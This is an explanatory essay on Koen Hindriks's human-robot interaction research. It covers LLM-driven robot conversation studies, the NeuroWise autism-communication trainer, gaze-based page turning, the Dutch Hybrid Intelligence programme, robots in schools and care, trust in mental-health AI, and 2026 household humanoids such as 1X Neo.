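Large language models gave the lab a much better way to produce conversation, and designers no longer have to write every reply in advance. But Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025) noted in *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* that although these models had improved conversations with robots, such conversations still fell short of those between people. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* and found them largely exploratory, with widely different set-ups and measures.

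A fluent robot can raise expectations it cannot meet. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, studied this problem with a robot waiter in a mock restaurant in Sweden. Ordinary software first sorted what a guest said into four categories, such as asking for a table or ordering, and GPT-4 then worded the reply. The researchers recruited 120 people, analysed the data of 113 and compared three versions of the robot:

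- The first only apologised when it failed to understand something.
- The second also told the guest what it had heard and what it had expected.
- The third explained at the start what it could do and that it might mishear.

Guests enjoyed the third version more than the first (3.93 against 3.34 out of 5) and were more willing to use it again (4.00 against 3.48). They did not rate it significantly higher for ease of use or trust in its performance. The second version did no better than the first. People seem to appreciate knowing a robot's limits, but prefer to hear about them before something goes wrong.

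The paper's test statistic for willingness to use the robot again, F = 1.48, is probably a misprint. It is too small to be significant for groups of this size, but the averages and standard deviations imply a significant value of about 5.3. The benefit here was a more pleasant conversation, and the study does not show that the robot would be a good waiter in a real restaurant.

*NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), with Hindriks among its eight authors, presents a web application rather than a robot. People use it to practise talking with "Alex", an autistic character played by a language model. The application is based on the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Most training teaches autistic people to adapt, whereas NeuroWise trains non-autistic people.

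In the exercise, Alex always has pizza on Friday, and the user comes home with Thai food. A language model classifies each of the user's messages, for instance as validating Alex's feelings or putting pressure on him. Fixed rules then raise or lower his stress level, which the user sees as a bar. If his stress rises sharply, a second component explains what Alex may be experiencing, and a third suggests how to respond.

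Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 30 non-autistic adults to NeuroWise or to the same conversation without the help. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with statements, for example that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people adapted to the usual social rules. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by 0.63 with NeuroWise and rose by 0.30 without it, a significant difference. NeuroWise users also needed fewer turns (a median of 8, compared with 11), but Alex was about equally stressed at the end in both groups.

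This is evidence of a benefit because it shows that people's attitudes changed, not just that they liked the software. But it covers only one scenario and the answers people gave immediately afterwards. It is also unclear how well Alex represents autistic people. Tang and colleagues checked the stress scores against those of two human raters, but wrote that future work needed to involve autistic collaborators. If the model portrays autism inaccurately, users may learn to understand Alex but still misunderstand an autistic friend.

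The explanations also differ from those Hindriks worked on in Delft, because NeuroWise generates a plausible account of what a fictional person feels. The only stored mental state to check this account against is a stress score.

Hindriks's work with language models now extends beyond social interaction. In *SciText2Eq*, Mo, Fu and colleagues, including Hindriks (2026), tested how well the models can write equations from passages in AI research papers.

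Some problems in interaction have little to do with language. When two people look at a document together, one of them often looks up when finished, and the other carries on. Cheng, Hindriks and Belopolsky (2026), in *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras*, used this habit to let a Pepper robot turn the pages on its tablet. A neural network estimates from the robot's ordinary camera whether the user is looking at the tablet, at the robot's face or elsewhere. The estimates are rough. In a pretest, the network recognised a look at the face only about half the time. The software therefore decides based on a full second of images:

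1. If more than 40% of the estimates point to the tablet, the user is reading.
2. If more than 50% then point to the robot's face, the user has finished, and the robot turns the page.

Twenty people tried the system without knowing that their gaze turned the pages, and the researchers analysed data from 17 of them. The system detected the end of a page in 77.6% of cases on average. Participants found it more human-like, comfortable and enjoyable than pressing a button, but felt less in control. They spent about a second longer on each page with the system and remembered the content equally well. The abstract slightly overstates the results by reporting a significant improvement in "perceived naturalness", because the ratings for "natural" did not differ significantly.

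The system worked at least 80% of the time for most participants, but half the time or less for four. One of the four wore glasses that reflected the sunlight. The other three rarely looked up at the robot when they finished reading, so they often had to wait until the page turned by itself after ten seconds.

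## Hybrid intelligence and his public views on social machines

In the Pocket Negotiator project, Hindriks and his colleagues in Delft divided the work of bargaining between a person and a program. Hybrid Intelligence, the Dutch research programme he takes part in at the VU, applies this idea much more widely. Its researchers want to combine human and machine intelligence so that people can do more rather than lose their work to machines.

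The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science gave the programme 20 million euros over ten years, according to Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*. The money comes from the Gravitation scheme of the Dutch Research Council, NWO. Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam, leads the programme. The founding partners are VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. The University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* dates the programme from 2019 to 2029 and says that Twente became an associate partner in 2021.

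Van Harmelen begins his case for the programme with failed forecasts. His slide deck *Hybrid Intelligence* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2017 that people should stop training as radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. It also quotes Elon Musk, who in 2015 expected fully autonomous cars in about three years. These examples show that full automation has taken longer than Hinton and Musk expected, but not that it will never come. The programme therefore also needs a reason to prefer collaboration when a machine could do the job alone.

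### The 2020 research agenda

*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) states that people want machines that challenge their thinking but do not want machines to rule them. The agenda has 26 authors, including Hindriks and his long-standing collaborators Jonker, Neerincx and van Riemsdijk, so its positions are not his alone.

The authors defined hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and achieves goals that neither could reach alone. The last condition is strict. A doctor and a diagnostic program would meet it only if together they found illnesses that both would miss on their own. The agenda has four parts:

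- Collaborative: how can AI systems work in synergy with people?
- Adaptive: how can they learn from people and from changing surroundings?
- Responsible: how can designers make sure that they behave ethically and lawfully?
- Explainable: how can people and machines share and explain what they know, want and plan?

Akata and colleagues considered "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe and want, essential for collaboration. In the salary negotiation described earlier, the applicant's agent uses first-order theory of mind when it works out that the employer wants people in the office. It uses second-order theory of mind when it also works out that the employer thinks home working matters a lot to the applicant. The agent can then exploit the employer's mistake by demanding a higher salary for giving up home working, which the applicant hardly cares about. Akata and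 colleagues also cited simulations in which second-order reasoning helped software agents both compete and cooperate.

They also warned that methods for dividing up tasks mostly come from teams with only software agents. People react differently to surprises and do not always accept orders from a machine, so a mixed team must be able to change who does what as it works.

Van Harmelen gives an example from surgery. Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, bought a robotic microscope, and in 2020 the surgeon Dalibor Vasilic called its possibilities endless. Two years later Vasilic complained that he had to adapt to the microscope because it could not anticipate his next step. It could move its arm and track instruments, but it had no model of his plan.

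The responsible part of the agenda deals partly with the people behind a system. If a system causes harm, the law could make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, or require the manufacturer to prove that it was not to blame. Another option is compulsory certification. Designers can also ask everyone affected what they value and turn the answers into requirements, though Akata and colleagues admitted that this step needs more research. For example, in one of their scenarios, a robot dog monitors the mood of a teenager with leukaemia and advises the medical staff. A programmer told only to "respect privacy" would not know whether the dog may pass on something the teenager said to it at night.

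The other half of the responsible part is about machines that reason about ethics themselves. A programmer can build in a moral theory, or let users state their own norms while the system runs. The authors noted that the right kind of support from personal technology depends heavily on the situation, which is a reason to let users set the norms. But users may have bad norms, so the system would still need some limits they cannot change.

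Akata and colleagues also asked how to verify that an agent stays within ethical limits. With GOAL and vGOAL, a model checker can show that a robot never breaks a rule, as long as someone can state the rule exactly. A system that keeps learning is harder to verify, because it may no longer behave like the version that passed the check. Akata and colleagues recognised this conflict between adaptability and safety and wanted constraints on what a system may learn.

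They wrote that studies consistently show that explanations increase users' trust. Kaptein's diabetes experiment, from the same year, is a reason for caution, because the children followed fewer of the app's recommendations when it gave reasons for them. Following recommendations is different from trusting the app, but designers who add explanations usually hope for both.

The 2020 agenda rested partly on the premise that AI fell short on general world knowledge and common sense. Large language models have since closed much of that gap, so the case for hybrid intelligence now depends more on responsibility and on how people want to live and work. The agenda has still influenced research. In VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, van Harmelen says that researchers have cited it hundreds of times and that the programme's conference, first held in Amsterdam,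 has since been held in Munich and Malmö.

### Hindriks's part in the programme

VU Amsterdam calls Hindriks a "participant" in the Hybrid Intelligence programme. Van Harmelen's slides list Hindriks under three of its cases: the classroom, paediatric oncology and the children's hospital. The launch announcement names three of the six principal investigators, van Harmelen, Maarten de Rijke and Max Welling. No source lists a formal office for Hindriks.

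Two of the three scenarios in the 2020 agenda are close to his own work. In one, the robot dog answers simple questions about diet or the day's schedule and passes medical ones to the staff. In the other, a Nao robot helps a child with learning difficulties. It works with a remedial teacher and an educational therapist, combines their expertise with its own observations and suggests changes to the child's programme. Akata and colleagues had early versions of these scenarios but called the results preliminary.

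### Conversation within three years

Hindriks's public statements are mostly about what robots can do for people and where they fall short. Apart from his 2019 paper for the round table on military drones, no statement by him on extinction risk, AI regulation or open letters has turned up.

In May 2020 he told Innovation Origins that within three years he hoped to make conversations with robots much more flexible, so that the robot would adapt to the person and not the other way round. He also wanted the robot to use its camera to respond to hand movements and other social cues. At the time, his team still often programmed its robots in advance. He thought groups might be the biggest challenge, because a robot facing two people could not determine which one to pay attention to.

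The verbal part of this hope came true almost on schedule. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and language models soon made conversations with robots much more flexible. The breakthrough came from training on huge amounts of text, not from the agent technology Hindriks had planned to build his assistant on.

The non-verbal part took longer. *Koen Hindriks in Intermediair*, VU Amsterdam's short summary of an interview with a Dutch careers magazine, still listed speech and facial expression as weaknesses in December 2023, six months after the three years were up. Chinmaya Mishra's doctoral research at Nijmegen, which Radboud University's *Eye gaze and facial expression of robots are essential for interaction* announced in April 2024, also examined gaze and facial expression. Mishra developed two systems to improve how robots use their faces.

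In January 2024 Hindriks also said that robots were still not good at recognising emotions, according to the VU. In late 2026 this is less true of text, since language models can often detect anger or sadness in a message. His doubt still seems reasonable for robots that have to read a face. In his group's 2026 gaze experiment, the software often failed to detect when someone looked at the robot's face, and gaze direction is simpler to detect than mood. But the experiment used an ordinary camera, so it is weak evidence of what the best available equipment could do.

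### Friends and teachers

The remark about emotions comes from VU Amsterdam's *Koen Hindriks in NEMO Kennislink* (2024), a summary of an interview with a Dutch popular-science site. According to the summary, people cannot build an empathic relationship with a robot, robots "will never really become your friend or teacher", and designers should not aim for that. The wording is the university's, so Hindriks may have put it less absolutely.

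He did see an advantage in robots not being quite like people, because nobody fears their judgement. He had made the same point in 2020 about children who struggle with arithmetic and are sensitive to what their parents and teachers think of them.

His colleague Mike Ligthart describes the relationship more warmly. In Hybrid Society's *How Smart Should Educational Robots Become?*, an episode of a podcast that Jonker and van Harmelen co-host, Ligthart explains how robots can build "real connections with children" and where the ethical limits are. In his slides, van Harmelen mentions a study by Ligthart and colleagues in which 46 children aged 8 to 10 had five conversations over two months. The researchers measured, among other things, whether the children wanted to continue and how much they disclosed about themselves.

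Researchers can study such bonds and still deny that robots are friends, because friendship in the usual sense requires both sides to care. A child can be attached to a robot, much as to a cuddly toy, and researchers can measure that attachment without believing that the robot feels anything.

The implications for design are less clear. A robot that remembers a child's rabbit and asks after it will probably hold the child's interest for longer, but it will also seem more like a friend. If friendship should not be the goal, designers need to know how much closeness is acceptable, and they cannot learn this from Hindriks's remark. They could at least have the robot be honest about what it is, and use the bond only to help the child, for example in getting through a hospital stay.

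It is also unclear why he thinks an empathic relationship is impossible. If it is because robots recognise emotions poorly, "never" is too strong, because recognition can improve. If it is because robots have no feelings, better recognition would not help, but the argument then depends on a philosophical claim that the summary does not defend.

The claim about teachers has become less obvious since 2020, when Hindriks said that a robot could detect a wrong answer but was not very good at finding out what had gone wrong. Language models can now often find the faulty step in a child's reasoning. A teacher still has to decide what the child should learn next, keep a class together and answer to the parents, so there is a good case for keeping robots in a supporting role, although it depends less than it did on their difficulty in diagnosing arithmetic mistakes.

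### Where there are too few staff

In the 2020 interview with Innovation Origins, Hindriks discussed a Nao robot at the Princess Máxima Centre, a hospital for children with cancer, where it could play a game or tell a story. Asked whether children in hospital need people around them to reduce their stress, he agreed and said of the robot that "this is not a replacement for a human being". But he added that parents are often stressed themselves and that children notice. Hindriks owned Interactive Robotics at the time, so he had a commercial interest in people accepting such robots.

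According to the VU's summary of the 2023 interview, Hindriks saw robots as a way to reduce workloads in care and schools. They could assist in maths and history lessons, practise sums with one child at a time and answer questions. If each of the 28 pupils in a class needs ten minutes of individual practice a day, that takes 280 minutes, which no teacher has, so a robot that does it takes no work away from anybody.

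It is different if the school then leaves a vacancy for a remedial teacher unfilled because the robot seems to cover the need. The robot has then replaced a person, even though the school has not dismissed anyone. *Casy study naar robots in de zorg* (2022), a study of nursing homes and home care by the Dutch research organisation TNO, identified opportunities for robots to support routine tasks and save work, and listed staff shortages as one of the reasons for interest in them. An employer can use the time saved to provide more personal care or to run a ward with fewer people. Whether a robot supports staff or replaces them therefore depends largely on the employer, and a designer can do little about it.

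The agenda's definition leaves unclear whether a robot that practises sums with children counts as hybrid intelligence. Lack of time is the only reason the teacher cannot give all 28 children individual practice without help. If that is enough to meet the definition, almost any labour-saving machine is hybrid intelligence. Otherwise the robot falls outside the definition, although it may still be very useful.

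### Trust in AI for mental health support

Mental health care also faces staff shortages. *Aligning Human-AI-Interaction Trust for Mental Health Support* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026), which Hindriks co-wrote with ten others, reviews research on AI in this field and argues that people mean different things when they call such a system trustworthy. AI researchers often look at technical qualities such as robustness, explainability and safety, while therapists care more about whether a response is appropriate and empathic, and whether the patient is better off in the long run.

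The paper proposed a framework with three layers of trust: one oriented towards people, one towards the AI system and one towards the interaction between them. It used the framework to compare evaluation methods, from automatic scores to clinically validated tests, and found large gaps between what language researchers measure and what patients need.

For example, someone with a compulsion to check the stove might ask a chatbot whether it is really off. A warm, reassuring answer may score well for empathy, but therapists generally try not to give such reassurance because it can keep the compulsion going. Evaluating one reply at a time would miss this problem.

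*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) analysed 135 papers on language technology and found too much reliance on generic measures and too little involvement of mental health professionals. This supports the diagnosis by Sun and colleagues, but a survey cannot show whether their framework leads to better systems.

The paper includes empathy among the things therapists look for in a system, which seems to conflict with the remark that nobody can have an empathic relationship with a robot. The two are compatible if evaluators judge how well a reply suits the person's feelings rather than whether the machine shares them.

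The main practical difficulty is supervision. In 2020 Akata and colleagues wanted human experts in the loop to prevent people from using a system for tasks it cannot do. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations with an AI between therapy sessions, concludes that this is not feasible at the scale of the demand. A rough calculation supports this conclusion, since a clinician spending five minutes on each conversation would need about 29,000 hours, or some 18 years of full-time work, to read them all.

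The paper recommends preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuous evaluation. Software would check every conversation, and clinicians would concentrate on those where their judgement matters most. The authors developed this framework, so they have a stake in its success. Still, it is probably the most realistic version of "support, not replace" for a service of this size. It works best for people who also have a therapist. Better supervision does not change the fact that the AI may be the only help available to somebody on a waiting list.

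### Household humanoids

Hindriks's most recent public doubts concern robots for housework. Niels Waarlo and Laurens Verhagen interviewed him for an article on the subject, which de Volkskrant published on 10 January 2026, and he also wrote about it on LinkedIn. According to VU Amsterdam's summary, he finds the technology impressive but thinks the timelines, economics and practical realities do not add up yet.

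At CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, LG presented CLOiD, a robot that it said could empty dishwashers, fold laundry and do light cooking in a "zero labor home" (PYMNTS, *AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Living Room*, 2026). Another household robot, SwitchBot's Onero H1, was not working when Gizmodo's reporter came to see it (*Humanoid Robots Are Here and Embarrassingly Bad at Being Our Servants*, 2026). Trade show demonstrations are weak evidence of what a robot can do, whether they succeed or fail.

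Neo, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the best test of his doubts so far. It costs 20,000 dollars and has its own AI, but for difficult tasks a 1X employee controls it remotely with a virtual reality headset (Sandoval, 2026, *Humanoid home robots are on the market*). The operator can see inside the customer's house, and 1X records the session so that the robot can learn from it.

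By October, Neo was on TIME's list of the year's best inventions (*1X Neo*, 2026). Ten days later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) ("Humanoids have finally come into our flats, but with one awkward catch"), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported that Neo was already on sale and identified the human operator as the catch.

Sceptics about the timelines therefore have to concede that a household humanoid reached the market in 2026, but the economics are still doubtful. Customers can also rent Neo for 499 dollars a month, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026), a Polish article about the robot's hands. If an operator costs 20 dollars an hour, 50 minutes of remote control a day would use up the subscription, leaving nothing to pay for the robot itself. The business can work only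 if Neo soon needs much less help, or if investors cover the losses in the meantime.

Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist at VUB, wrote that robotics companies raised 40.7 billion dollars in 2025, but he expects humanoids to improve step by step rather than become all-round assistants overnight. The hardware is already good. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described Neo's hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but concluded that everyday chores still require more reliable autonomy. On the practical side, Hindriks's scepticism still holds in late 2026, because a household that buys Neo gets some of its help with the laundry from a stranger who can look around the house.
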